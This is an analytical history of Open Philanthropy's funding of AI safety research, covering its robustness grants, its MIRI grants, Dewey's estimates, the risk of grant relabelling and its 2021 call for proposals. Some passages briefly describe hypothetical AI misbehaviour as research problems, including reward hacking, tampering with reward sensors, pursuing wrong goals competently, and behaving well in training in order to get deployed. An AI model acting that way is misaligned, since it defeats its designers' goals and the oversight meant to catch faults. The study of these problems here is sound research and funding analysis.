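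Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accepted that models might be improving on average, but thought worst-case robustness had barely improved. They also considered the argument that several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough in practice, and replied that complicated safeguards are hard for outsiders to test. Another argument was that preventing harmful answers might be easier than classifying images, because a model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. They replied that people can ask for such instructions in many forms, including a series of innocent-looking questions.

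This last claim is difficult to verify. The paper relies on case studies and does not measure robustness over time. If tests are as unreliable as it argues, nobody can be very sure how much worst-case robustness has changed. Still, most models continued to produce harmful text under attack, so the problem had not gone away as AI became more capable.

That result gives a funder reasons both for and against supporting robustness research. Ordinary progress in AI was not about to solve the problem, so extra research was not obviously redundant. But the problem was also harder to solve than Mądry and colleagues had hoped in 2017, when they wrote that secure neural networks were within reach. Rando and colleagues still recommended more scientific work on narrow, well-defined problems, because researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of securing language models in general.

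## Why were reliability problems funded when more alignment-specific ones were available?

The question assumes that Open Philanthropy preferred robustness to problems closer to alignment. For its funding as a whole, that isn't what happened. In his May 2016 essay, Karnofsky listed the technical challenges the foundation had come across so far, and most of them were not about robustness:

- value learning, in which a system learns what other agents value, for example through inverse reinforcement learning
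- reinforcement learning systems that don't seize control of their own rewards, don't have unreasonably far-reaching effects, and cope with a gap between the reward their designers wrote down and the one they meant
- reliable and usable machine learning, including transparency and the ability to withstand, or at least detect, large changes in the inputs
- formal specification and verification of AI systems
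- a better theoretical understanding of the properties a powerful AI system should have
- several problems connected with an approach that Christiano had described in a series of blog posts

The only challenge Karnofsky explained in detail was a system that tampers with its own reward sensor. A year later, Dewey named reward learning and reliability as priorities without ranking them. Open Philanthropy funded Levine and Dragan to study robots with wrongly specified goals, and projects on giving AI systems the right goals received roughly twice as much faculty grant money as projects that named robustness or security.

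Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, which aimed at alignment more directly than most of the professors did. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, another $2,652,500 in February 2019. Those three grants total $6.9 million, compared with about $3.7 million for the four faculty projects on robustness or security.

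At Stanford, Open Philanthropy left it to Liang to propose the topics. This doesn't fully explain why it funded reliability problems, since it could have turned him down. But a funder that chooses successful machine learning professors and asks them for ideas will presumably hear about problems that machine learning researchers already recognise.

So it is misleading to say that the foundation chose reliability problems over more alignment-specific ones. But that doesn't explain why it didn't spend its robustness money on value learning or on MIRI. In 2016 it gave MIRI only a third of the annual sum it had considered.

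### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, a month after Karnofsky's essay, six researchers published a paper that made accident risk look like ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
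| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective is right but the learning is poor | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
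| The objective is right but the learning is poor | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

Only the last of these is a robustness problem, and adversarial examples have no heading of their own. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on one distribution of inputs to do well on a different one most of the time, and to detect when it was doing badly so that it could act cautiously or request human input.

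One known method weights each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which is how common *x* is in use divided by how common it was in training. Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of a driving system's 10,000 training examples but 20% of its later driving. Each snowy example then gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200, and a fifth of the estimate rests on ten examples. If the training data contain no snow, the method has no snowy examples to reweight. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption, so a system relying on it could fail silently.

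*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) deliberately left out superintelligent machines. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that including them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah's post on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), similarly said that earlier discussion had been mostly hypothetical and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

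Amodei said in an August 2016 interview, Conn's *Transcript* (2016), that he had found useful work on these problems scattered across largely unrelated papers. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that people were already building or would build within a few years. AI researchers responded better than he had expected. Even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of worries about long-term AI risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because they couldn't see how anyone would work on the problem, and that they could now sit down and write a paper about it.

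People already worried about long-term risk also welcomed Google Brain's research agenda. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone and thought the problems it listed mattered for both near-term and long-term safety.

In a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of the foundation. They were evidently Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, whom the foundation named as advisors in its account of the first MIRI grant.

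This limits the paper's value as evidence about the foundation's judgement. The foundation was already asking its advisors which technical challenges mattered most when Karnofsky wrote his May list, and advisors later reviewed professors' proposals. The list, the paper and the reviews are therefore not three independent opinions, even if they agree. The paper was also public, so any professor who wanted a grant could use it as a guide to what the foundation liked.

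Making the problems familiar may have shifted attention toward those that were already well studied. Amodei said in the interview that all five were relevant to what Bostrom feared, but he singled out side effects and reward hacking. There was less earlier research on these two, and Amodei and colleagues could offer only preliminary ideas about them. Distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizable literature. A professor choosing from the five would find robustness the easiest to start on, although other problems on the list were closer to alignment.

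Critics have since criticised the paper's approach from opposite sides. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects that such frameworks neglect. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that alignment researchers gave up clear thinking about very advanced AI to conform to machine learning's way of describing things. The second criticism is directly relevant to Open Philanthropy's strategy, since the foundation wanted machine learning researchers to recognise the problems as their own.

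### Reasons stated, implied and inferred

Open Philanthropy never published an explanation of why it funded robustness in particular. There are six plausible reasons, and the evidence for them varies:

| Possible reason | Evidence that it influenced the foundation |
| --- | --- |
| A community needs concrete problems to gather around | Stated by Karnofsky |
| Machine learning researchers already had the skills | Stated by Dewey, about alignment research in general |
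| Robustness was common ground between researchers and funder | Implied by Dewey's account of his conversations |
| Experiments could check progress | Implied: Liang and Amodei stated it, and the foundation reported Liang's view without objection |
| The work would be useful under many forecasts | Inferred from a general principle that Karnofsky stated |
| It avoided alarming claims | Inferred from a worry that Karnofsky stated |

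Karnofsky's remark about community is the clearest explanation. He wrote that technical work done at the time could help build up the community that would later deal with more advanced systems, and that this would be difficult without concrete challenges. A student can try to make a speech recogniser notice when it doesn't understand an accent, for example, but "preventing catastrophe" is too vague for a thesis. A problem mainly has to be concrete to serve this purpose. Karnofsky also wanted the people he supported to do good and plausibly useful work, but that is a lower standard than working on the most important problem available.

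A similar argument was that reliability problems could be studied through experiments. Liang expected "empirically verifiable progress" on his topics, and Amodei described a loop in which a researcher suspects a fault, tests for it and tries again. Experimental results appeal to a foundation whose senior staff aren't machine learning researchers, but they were not always reliable, since attackers kept breaking defences that had passed their inventors' tests.

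But researchers could also run experiments on reward learning. In his 2017 talk, Dewey praised joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind in which a system learned from a person's ratings of its behaviour. Levine and Dragan could test wrongly specified goals on robots. Ease of experiment therefore explains why the foundation liked machine learning research in general, but does little to explain why it chose robustness in particular.

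Researchers' existing interests better explain why Open Philanthropy funded reliability problems. Dewey had easily found common ground with these researchers. Liang argued that his research would clarify how existing work on reliable machine learning related to the risks of advanced AI, and that this could bring more and better researchers to work on those risks. If he was right, robustness had an advantage for recruiting because many potential recruits were already working on it.

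Karnofsky preferred work that seemed "robustly likely to be useful", whatever form transformative AI took and whenever it came. A system that recognises unfamiliar situations would be valuable in most of those futures. But his main example was increasing the number of people thinking about the risks, and he did not apply the principle to robustness, which weakens it as an explanation for the funding. Dewey also gave priority to work that would help if very advanced AI arrived within about 20 years, which favoured methods that suited existing neural networks.

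Robustness research was unlikely to attract the alarming, exaggerated publicity that Karnofsky feared. A professor could study misclassified photographs without predicting anything about superintelligence, and Amodei was pleased that news stories about his paper described practical engineers instead of killer robots. However, no one at the foundation said that this was why it funded robustness. Avoiding alarming topics could also have a drawback, since a professor who never has to discuss catastrophe can easily go on ignoring it.

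Dewey also had a more technical reason. In a mid-2017 post about MIRI's research, *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, he described AI systems that would act more conservatively and consult people more when they detected that they were in unfamiliar territory or that people might not approve of their plans. He thought researchers could pursue this by teaching systems to reason in ways people endorse, or by studying properties like calibration directly. So Dewey regarded at least some reliability research as part of alignment, not an alternative to it.

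### Why did MIRI get less than it could have used?

MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, was almost the opposite of research on image classifiers. Much of it concerned *highly reliable agent design*, which aims to describe in a complete and principled way how an ideal system would reason and make decisions. One topic was logical uncertainty. Suppose a system has to estimate the chance that the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Logic already fixes the answer, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance on what to believe before doing the calculation.

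The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that, of three broad challenges in alignment, designing a reliable agent raised the most questions researchers could already work on, so MIRI did not think it was choosing importance over tractability. MIRI considered a question tractable if researchers could make progress on it with mathematics, whereas Amodei wanted problems he could test on a working system.

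Open Philanthropy put unusual effort into judging this research. According to its page on the 2016 grant, MIRI submitted five recent results. Two technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

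Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The foundation's advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. The foundation was more tentative in concluding that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with alternatives.

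MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. An unfavourable review is weaker evidence against the work if good work would also have received one. But if no feasible review could count against an agenda, a funder has no way to learn that it is failing. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to such reviews beyond the conversations it was already having.

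Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It chose $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy said it gave anything at all partly because of its own uncertainty. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also described the problem of aligning AI systems in depth as early as 2001, when few others were interested, and its research was less likely than other safety research to attract traditional funders because it was so unusual.

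One of the foundation's reservations concerned MIRI's reputation. It believed that MIRI's way of talking about alignment had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to be associated with it. It also worried that a large grant might look like a strong endorsement, since it had made few others in the field. These worries follow from a strategy of making safety respectable, but they don't concern whether MIRI's mathematics was useful, so the smaller grant was not purely a scientific judgement.

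In 2017, Open Philanthropy changed its position and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate and about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher, generally considered outstanding in the field, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly.

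Logical induction was the unpublished fifth result from the year before, and no outside academic had reviewed it then. MIRI had thought it more impressive than its older work, and the new review suggests that MIRI was right. Most of the advisors' opinions and arguments still left the foundation sceptical. But the foundation now had better reason to think that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and hits-based giving is meant to fund work with that kind of chance.

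### Dewey's estimate and MIRI's replies

Dewey wrote his post in the months between the two decisions. He warned that some of it was very likely mistaken, because colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with it in ways he took seriously. He summarised MIRI's case as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
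2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make a very capable system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Researchers should therefore work out such an account first.

Dewey accepted much of this, including the claim that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that MIRI's approach would provide better ones. He had found no case in which researchers used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to explain, predict or fix a fault in a real system. The approach also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, even among those he considered most thoughtful about the risks.

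Because of these two doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano, and he thought there was roughly a 75% chance that it was more promising. Since people were working on such alternatives, he lowered his estimate for MIRI's approach to 10%.

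That figure alone can't explain why Dewey preferred other grants, because a 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is excellent by the standards of hits-based giving. The risky grant in Karnofsky's own example had the same chance of success. Dewey gave more weight to field building. He expected most of the value of the foundation's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks, and MIRI's research had attracted few machine learning researchers. In MIRI's favor, he thought its research was much more likely than other alignment work to be neglected by everyone else. He was glad to support some of it, but thought MIRI was already about the right size.

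Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments. He thought the summary was decent but restated the third step to say that many design choices that look small early on can make a system extremely difficult to align later. He compared this to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the string's length, which seemed minor but was still causing security faults decades later. He did not expect every serious flaw to cause a catastrophe. More often, he thought, the system would fail to work or would be so obviously misaligned that nobody would deploy it.

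Soares also disputed Dewey's argument about precedent. He replied that the ideal reasoners Dewey had in mind had influenced practice little because they combined insights the field was already using. He considered the work of Shannon and Turing and the use of Bayesian probability in machine learning better examples of useful theory. These examples show that basic theory can matter enormously, but they are weaker evidence of how often a new theoretical programme does, because people remember them for having succeeded.

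Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano replied that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that many of their difficulties would also arise for MIRI's approach. For example, an ideal reasoner also learns from limited experience, so it can go wrong in new situations much as a neural network does. He thought this was a reason to focus on the difficulties the two approaches shared.

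This is probably the best technical argument for treating reliability as useful under many forecasts, and it came from one of the foundation's advisors. If both theoretical and practical routes to alignment need a solution to the same problem, a funder can support research on it without knowing which route will succeed. The other commenter disagreed, arguing that if the ideal reasoner was unreliable, researchers should look for a better ideal instead of fixing the one they had.

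*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described highly reliable agent design as one of the most controversial approaches in AI safety. Viktoriya Krakovna, quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s highly reliable agent design work*, thought that a field should cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and that MIRI explored a combination of assumptions no other group did. A funder could accept this argument and still give most of its money to professors, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy did with its technical safety grants.

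### Did tractable problems need a safety funder?

University laboratories like problems that are well defined, easy to test and likely to lead to publications. Other funders and companies like the same qualities, so the more a problem has them, the less it may need money from a foundation worried about catastrophe. This is the most serious objection to the choice of topics.

Suppose 200 people already work on robustness and 10 on a neglected alignment problem, and that every doubling of the people on either problem is worth the same amount of progress. A funder can pay for 10 more researchers:

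- on robustness, they add log₂(210/200), or about 0.07 of a doubling
- on the neglected problem, they add log₂(20/10), or one whole doubling

A doubling on robustness would have to be worth about 14 times as much for the funder to prefer it.

The foundation's own staff and advisors supplied much of the evidence for the objection that reliability problems were not neglected. Amodei and colleagues described the large existing literature on distributional shift. Amodei became interested in safety partly because speech recognisers that worked well on clear American speech did terribly on accents and noise, a flaw that any company selling such a product has a reason to fix. Karnofsky acknowledged that laboratories and researchers might pursue essentially every relevant approach, which would make the foundation's work superfluous. Dewey counted neglect by other funders as a point in MIRI's favour,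 and the same reasoning counts against funding robustness research.

Companies did not eliminate the problem, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) still listed adversarial robustness among the challenges nobody had fully solved. But if many people have worked on a problem for years without solving it, a few more researchers may not make much difference.

A better explanation is that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to draw more researchers into safety work. Dewey wrote that technical safety work, except MIRI's, was not generally short of money but lacked people, and that finding them took a lot of staff time. In that case, the foundation may not have been able to put 10 good machine learning researchers on the neglected problem. It could pay them to work on robustness, talk with them about the larger risks, and hope that some would switch problems.

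In the example, if 2 of the 10 robustness researchers later switch to the neglected problem, they add log₂(12/10), or about 0.26 of a doubling, there. That is nearly four times what all 10 added to robustness, but much less than the full doubling from hiring 10 people for the neglected problem directly. The answer therefore depends on direct hiring being impossible and on some researchers switching. If none switch, the funder gets only the 0.07 of a doubling in robustness.

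Dewey wrote that safety research had to be among the most promising available if it was to build the field well, and he explicitly rejected funding work that would attract researchers but was unlikely to help. By that standard, robustness research had to be valuable in itself. His argument about cautious systems that consult people gives a reason to think some of it was, particularly the work on calibration and unfamiliar inputs. That reason is weaker for defences against tiny changes to images.

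Some critics now think that practical safety research did harm. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance their systems in the name of safety. His criticism is mainly about research connected with those companies, and it applies less to a professor proving that a small classifier is robust. It is also unclear what funding more alignment-specific work would have achieved. In the comments on an earlier *What just happened?* post, one reader thought that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have funded a small team's attempt to build a safe self-improving AI. Another doubted this, because Yudkowsky had said that he already considered the situation hopeless in 2015.

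## How did Open Philanthropy judge the strategy, and what did it change?

In April 2017, Open Philanthropy gave its clearest public assessment of paying academics to work on AI safety. The assessment covered the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, to which Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000. By then the projects had been running for about a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy was about to commit larger sums to Liang and the Montreal group.

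### Results of the 2015 competition

The competition funded 37 projects. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey thought four of them particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Staff had more mixed opinions of three other groups:

- Six projects dealt with policy and strategy. Staff thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these would have happened anyway, and they doubted that the foundation would have wanted to fund them directly.
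- Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, who might well have done similar work without the money.
- Two grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which tries to improve people's reasoning, and to its summer programme. Staff expected these to be valuable, and the foundation later funded both recipients itself.

These numbers add up to 29, so at least eight projects received no verdict. Dewey had relatively low confidence in his judgements because the foundation had not evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped the institute run the competition, so he was partly judging his own work.

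The institute reported that the competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project, and 87 workshops. The workshop figure includes events that grantees merely took part in, so it is a poor measure of how many new events the money created. Neither figure shows whether anyone changed what they worked on.

In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original explanation of the contribution, the foundation's staff wrote that they did not expect to be able to judge confidently how far the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits depended on the field's long-term development. They planned to track publications and conference presentations, which is roughly what they did.

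Open Philanthropy became less sure how much its money had added. In 2015 it thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the extra proposals without its contribution. By 2017 it thought it plausible that the institute would have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of the eight went fairly well, and two made less progress than expected.

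Dividing the contribution by eight gives about $148,000 per extra project. If the institute would have funded half of them anyway, the cost per extra project doubles to about $297,000, although the other grantees would then have received larger grants.

Staff conceded that their money had probably contributed little to the field's overall growth. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant for the foundation, believed that taking part had been worth the money. He was less confident that it had been worth the large amount of time he had spent on it.

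In the 2015 explanation, staff already listed robustness to changes of context and calibrated uncertainty among the directions they found particularly promising, though with low confidence. This was about a year before Amodei, Olah and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and almost two years before the main grant to Liang. The foundation's interest in these problems therefore didn't begin with professors' proposals.

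Staff also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, possibly because the application was too much work for the modest sums on offer. The later grants to Liang, Bengio and Abbeel went to the kind of researcher the competition had struggled to attract, and Dewey's planning grants paid some of them for the time they spent on a proposal.

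### The problem of relabelling

The main lesson staff drew in 2017 was a growing worry that the money might not have changed what researchers did, and that they might just be relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. Staff contrasted relabelling with trying to identify or solve open problems in "AI control or reliability", so a project on reliability could be real safety research.

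Staff mostly avoided naming projects, to protect the grantees' reputations, and they didn't estimate how common relabelling was. Relabelling can also happen without any dishonesty, because laboratories can move money between projects. Suppose two students in a laboratory would study robustness even without a grant, and a funder pays for three students to work on it. The professor assigns those two to the grant, recruits one more, and spends the money this frees on two students in other subjects, so the funder sees three good robustness projects but has added only one.

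The size of the 2015 grants may have made this worse. Many ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Staff were surprised by how little the projects cost. Finalists may have asked for less partly because they had heard that smaller requests stood a better chance, which GiveWell had described as putting pressure on budgets. A researcher who receives less than the cost of a student can more easily add the money to existing work than start a new line of work with it.

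The later faculty grants were mostly large enough to pay for several students, so they could at least have funded a real change of direction. The foundation also had long conversations with Liang and warned Bengio about unpromising directions. The warning came three months after the review and looks like a response to the lesson, although the foundation didn't say so.

But these safeguards mainly tested whether the foundation liked a project. In the example, all three robustness projects could pass that test, including the two that would have happened anyway. To detect relabelling, the foundation would have had to ask what each student would work on without the grant, and compare the answer with the laboratory's earlier papers. Even then, the professor's answer might be unreliable, because the professor might not know what the student would otherwise do and would certainly be aware of which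 answer the foundation preferred.

The objection is weaker if the foundation mainly hoped that students would switch problems later. In that case it was paying for the conversations about risk, and it should have judged the grants by what the students did next.

### The internal review

In his review of 2017, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had completed an internal "portfolio review" of its AI grants, which discussed their impact, the lessons learned and what to expect in future. He said the foundation might publish a summary. Berger and Oehlsen's later account of the early years includes none of the portfolio review's findings, and it is unclear whether a summary ever appeared.

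The review probably came too early to show much about the professors. The main grants to Liang, the Montreal group, and Levine and Dragan had all begun in 2017, and Karnofsky expected most grants to take several years to have any noticeable effect.

He reported "hints of impact" from two other programmes, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. The foundation believed that a grantee had played a significant role in passing two bills in Illinois, and all of the 25 largest American grocers had made pledges to animal welfare campaigners. He made no similar claim for AI. He explained that the other two programmes were more mature and aimed at nearer-term results, so the lack of a claim isn't evidence that the AI work failed. The difference does show that a campaign with a definite demand is much easier to evaluate than an attempt to build a research field.

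The foundation had also tested important assumptions behind those two programmes. One researcher examined whether reducing imprisonment increases crime, and another whether hens are better off in cage-free systems. Karnofsky listed no comparable study for AI. The foundation could, for example, have surveyed students in funded and unfunded laboratories to see whether the grants changed what they wanted to work on.

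### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas had first introduced Karnofsky to AI risk, thought money would buy little useful research even from people who sincerely tried to help, so preventing relabelling would not have satisfied him. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that almost everyone in AI safety worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He thought that if they could get funding for that, they had no reason to try something harder and probably fail. He added that the field had no way to recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

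He was equally doubtful about recruiting stars. He wrote that a funder could not pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he meant that anyone could see how good they were, because people in their fields can quickly tell which results are right. He argued that such people might do worse where feedback is slow, and that they had chosen fields where their talent would be visible, not necessarily where it was most needed. He also thought the ability to find the real difficulties in alignment was probably rare.

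Yudkowsky's description closely fits part of Open Philanthropy's strategy, though he did not name its professors in this passage. The foundation looked for researchers with impressive records in machine learning, where a test score can settle many arguments, and tried to interest them in a problem that had no such score. Yudkowsky also had little hope for anyone who had waited for someone else to give them a persuasive argument about the danger, and Dewey's programme consisted largely of supplying such arguments.

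The history of robustness research partly supports Yudkowsky's claim, since many published defences had only appeared to succeed. But other researchers in the field found the mistakes, often by attacking the defences, so the field could recognise false progress on this narrow problem. His claim is more convincing about aligning an AI system more capable than its examiners, since nobody can run a similar test on a system that doesn't exist yet.

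Yudkowsky proposed separating two kinds of payment. Funders could promise large rewards, after the fact, to anyone who produced good work, and separately take a chance on people who might produce it later. Rewarding finished work avoids paying for promises, but someone still has to decide which work is good. Yudkowsky thought funders could not do this without his help, which he said he did not have the stamina to give. If he was right, his prizes would have faced the same difficulty as the foundation's grants. A reward that comes years later also doesn't cover a student's living expenses during the research.

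He conceded that very talented people were more likely than most to make important contributions, especially if they were still in their twenties, truly interested in the subject and well read on it. The foundation wanted students much like this for its fellowship, so by his reasoning the fellowship was a more reasonable gamble than a grant to an eminent professor.

Persuading mainstream researchers can also help even if few of them ever solve a hard alignment problem, because governments and companies ask them for advice and are unlikely to take precautions that most leading experts dismiss. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't count against this benefit, since he was assessing the research that money could buy. But it does mean that a funder who justifies grants by their influence should not also count every paper as progress on alignment.

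Yudkowsky later made a broader criticism of the foundation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had been badly wrong about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and he thought these beliefs had controlled the funding. He asked readers to check this account before he built a larger criticism on it. If he is right about timing, relying on five-year doctorates looks worse, but his criticism is more about the foundation's forecasts than its use of academics.

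### The call for proposals of 2021

By late 2021, Open Philanthropy was publishing a list of problems and inviting anyone to apply, rather than finding professors and asking them for ideas. It offered up to $1 million over two years for projects that used deep learning to make progress on alignment. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained that it was funding this work because AI systems more capable than people might acquire undesirable objectives, seek power to achieve them, and leave people with little or no influence over the future.

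The call named four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in their rewards
- techniques that help people give good feedback on behaviour too complicated for them to judge unaided
- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network
- systems that are truthful and accurately report what they believe

Robustness was not on the list, but one of its concerns remained under another name. Beckstead and Bergal described "competent misgeneralization", in which a system behaves well in training but, in new circumstances, keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong objective. For example, a delivery robot trained only in buildings where the post room is next to the lift may learn to go to the lift. In a building with a different layout, it will then navigate skilfully to the lift instead of the post room.

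This is a problem of distribution shift, but it differs from the failures in most robustness research. An image classifier shown an altered panda gets the answer wrong, whereas the robot still avoids obstacles and finds its way. In a more powerful system, those remaining abilities would make the wrong goal dangerous. Beckstead and Bergal also worried that a sophisticated system might behave well in training in order to be deployed.

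The call included a much more explicit check on relevance than the earlier grants had. Applicants had to explain how success would help avoid these failures or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI systems take control from people. The foundation said it would examine the answers critically. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months, and by default the foundation would not renew their grants.

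This would catch a proposal with no connection to alignment, but not one that the applicant would have carried out anyway, and a good writer can invent a connection. The main advantage over the earlier method was that applicants had to put their argument in writing, so the foundation could compare many arguments side by side. But a two-year project leaves a researcher less room to learn about the problem and change course, and the foundation had especially valued that flexibility in Liang's grant.

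Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, to criticize its draft, but told them it was unlikely to add or remove directions. After the 2015 competition, staff had decided to get advice on future competitions from people in the relevant academic field. The forum's readers already cared about alignment, so they were probably better at judging a project's relevance than at predicting how an unconvinced professor would react to the call.

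Steinhardt, one of the researchers Open Philanthropy had funded, also helped set the topics for its 2021 request for proposals. Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) lists him as a co-author of the research direction on measuring risks.

### Who won the money?

The call was open to people in companies and to independent researchers, but 23 of the 24 recipients named in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* were at universities or academic institutes. The other was at the Allen Institute for AI. The same source gives the total as $16,604,737, more than the ten main faculty grants of 2016–2020 combined.

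| Direction | Named recipients |
| --- | --- |
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The recipients worked at 21 institutions. Only one recipient was at Berkeley, which had received about two-thirds of the earlier faculty money. The open call evidently reached more departments than Dewey had by approaching researchers personally, although by then there were also more researchers to reach. The foundation still preferred professors, or at least liked their proposals best, but it no longer left the choice of problem entirely to them.

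Two of those named had the kind of career that Dewey had hoped the talent pipeline would produce. Ruth Fong, an AI fellow in the class of 2018, was now at Princeton and won money for interpretability, which she had studied as a student. David Krueger, a former graduate student of Bengio's, was now at Cambridge. But Krueger was already helping people enter AI safety in 2017, the year of the Montreal grant, so he didn't need that grant to persuade him.

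Open Philanthropy may have changed its method as much because of a change in staff as because of anything it learned from the grants. Dewey was still the investigator for the fellowship class of April 2021, but he had apparently left by October, when Beckstead and Bergal published their call. The foundation did not present the change as a correction of its earlier approach.

### Renewals and later fellows

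Liang was one of the original professors whose support continued. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford another $1,500,000 over three years for his work on "AI safety and alignment", or $500,000 a year, up from about $334,000 under the first grant. The foundation again hoped for technical progress and a pipeline of younger researchers, and now specified that those researchers would work on alignment.

The renewal suggests that the foundation was reasonably satisfied with Liang's work, judged by the tests it had set in 2017. But it published no assessment and didn't say how many students had stayed in safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether Liang had done very well or just well enough to be renewed.

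Open Philanthropy also later gave Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, $2 million over two years for research on AI safety. This was $1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year for Bengio, Pineau and Precup together under the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy did not say in the announcement what the earlier money had achieved or whether Bengio had come near the limit on unpromising directions.

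The fellowship also continued with the same criteria. For 2021, Open Philanthropy set aside about $1 million for fellows chosen from 397 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 1%. It gave the number of fellows as four, although its announcement describes five. One fellow, Collin Burns, wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and aligned with human values. Another, Jared Quincy Davis, wanted to apply recent advances in machine learning more widely and speed up technological progress, so the foundation was still willing to fund people whose topics had no obvious connection to safety.

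Open Philanthropy supported 11 fellows in the 2022 class at an estimated cost of $1,840,000, and split the cost of five of them equally with the Future of Life Institute. At least six of the 11 described their interests in terms of aligning AI with people's values or intentions, which no fellow in the 2018 class had done.

Robustness remained common in the 2022 class, often together with alignment:

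- Adam Gleave studied how to make reinforcement learning systems robust in unfamiliar situations, with an emphasis on learning values. He had shown that an opponent behaving almost at random could make such a system fail.
- Cassidy Laidlaw worked on uncertainty in reward learning and on robustness to attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen.
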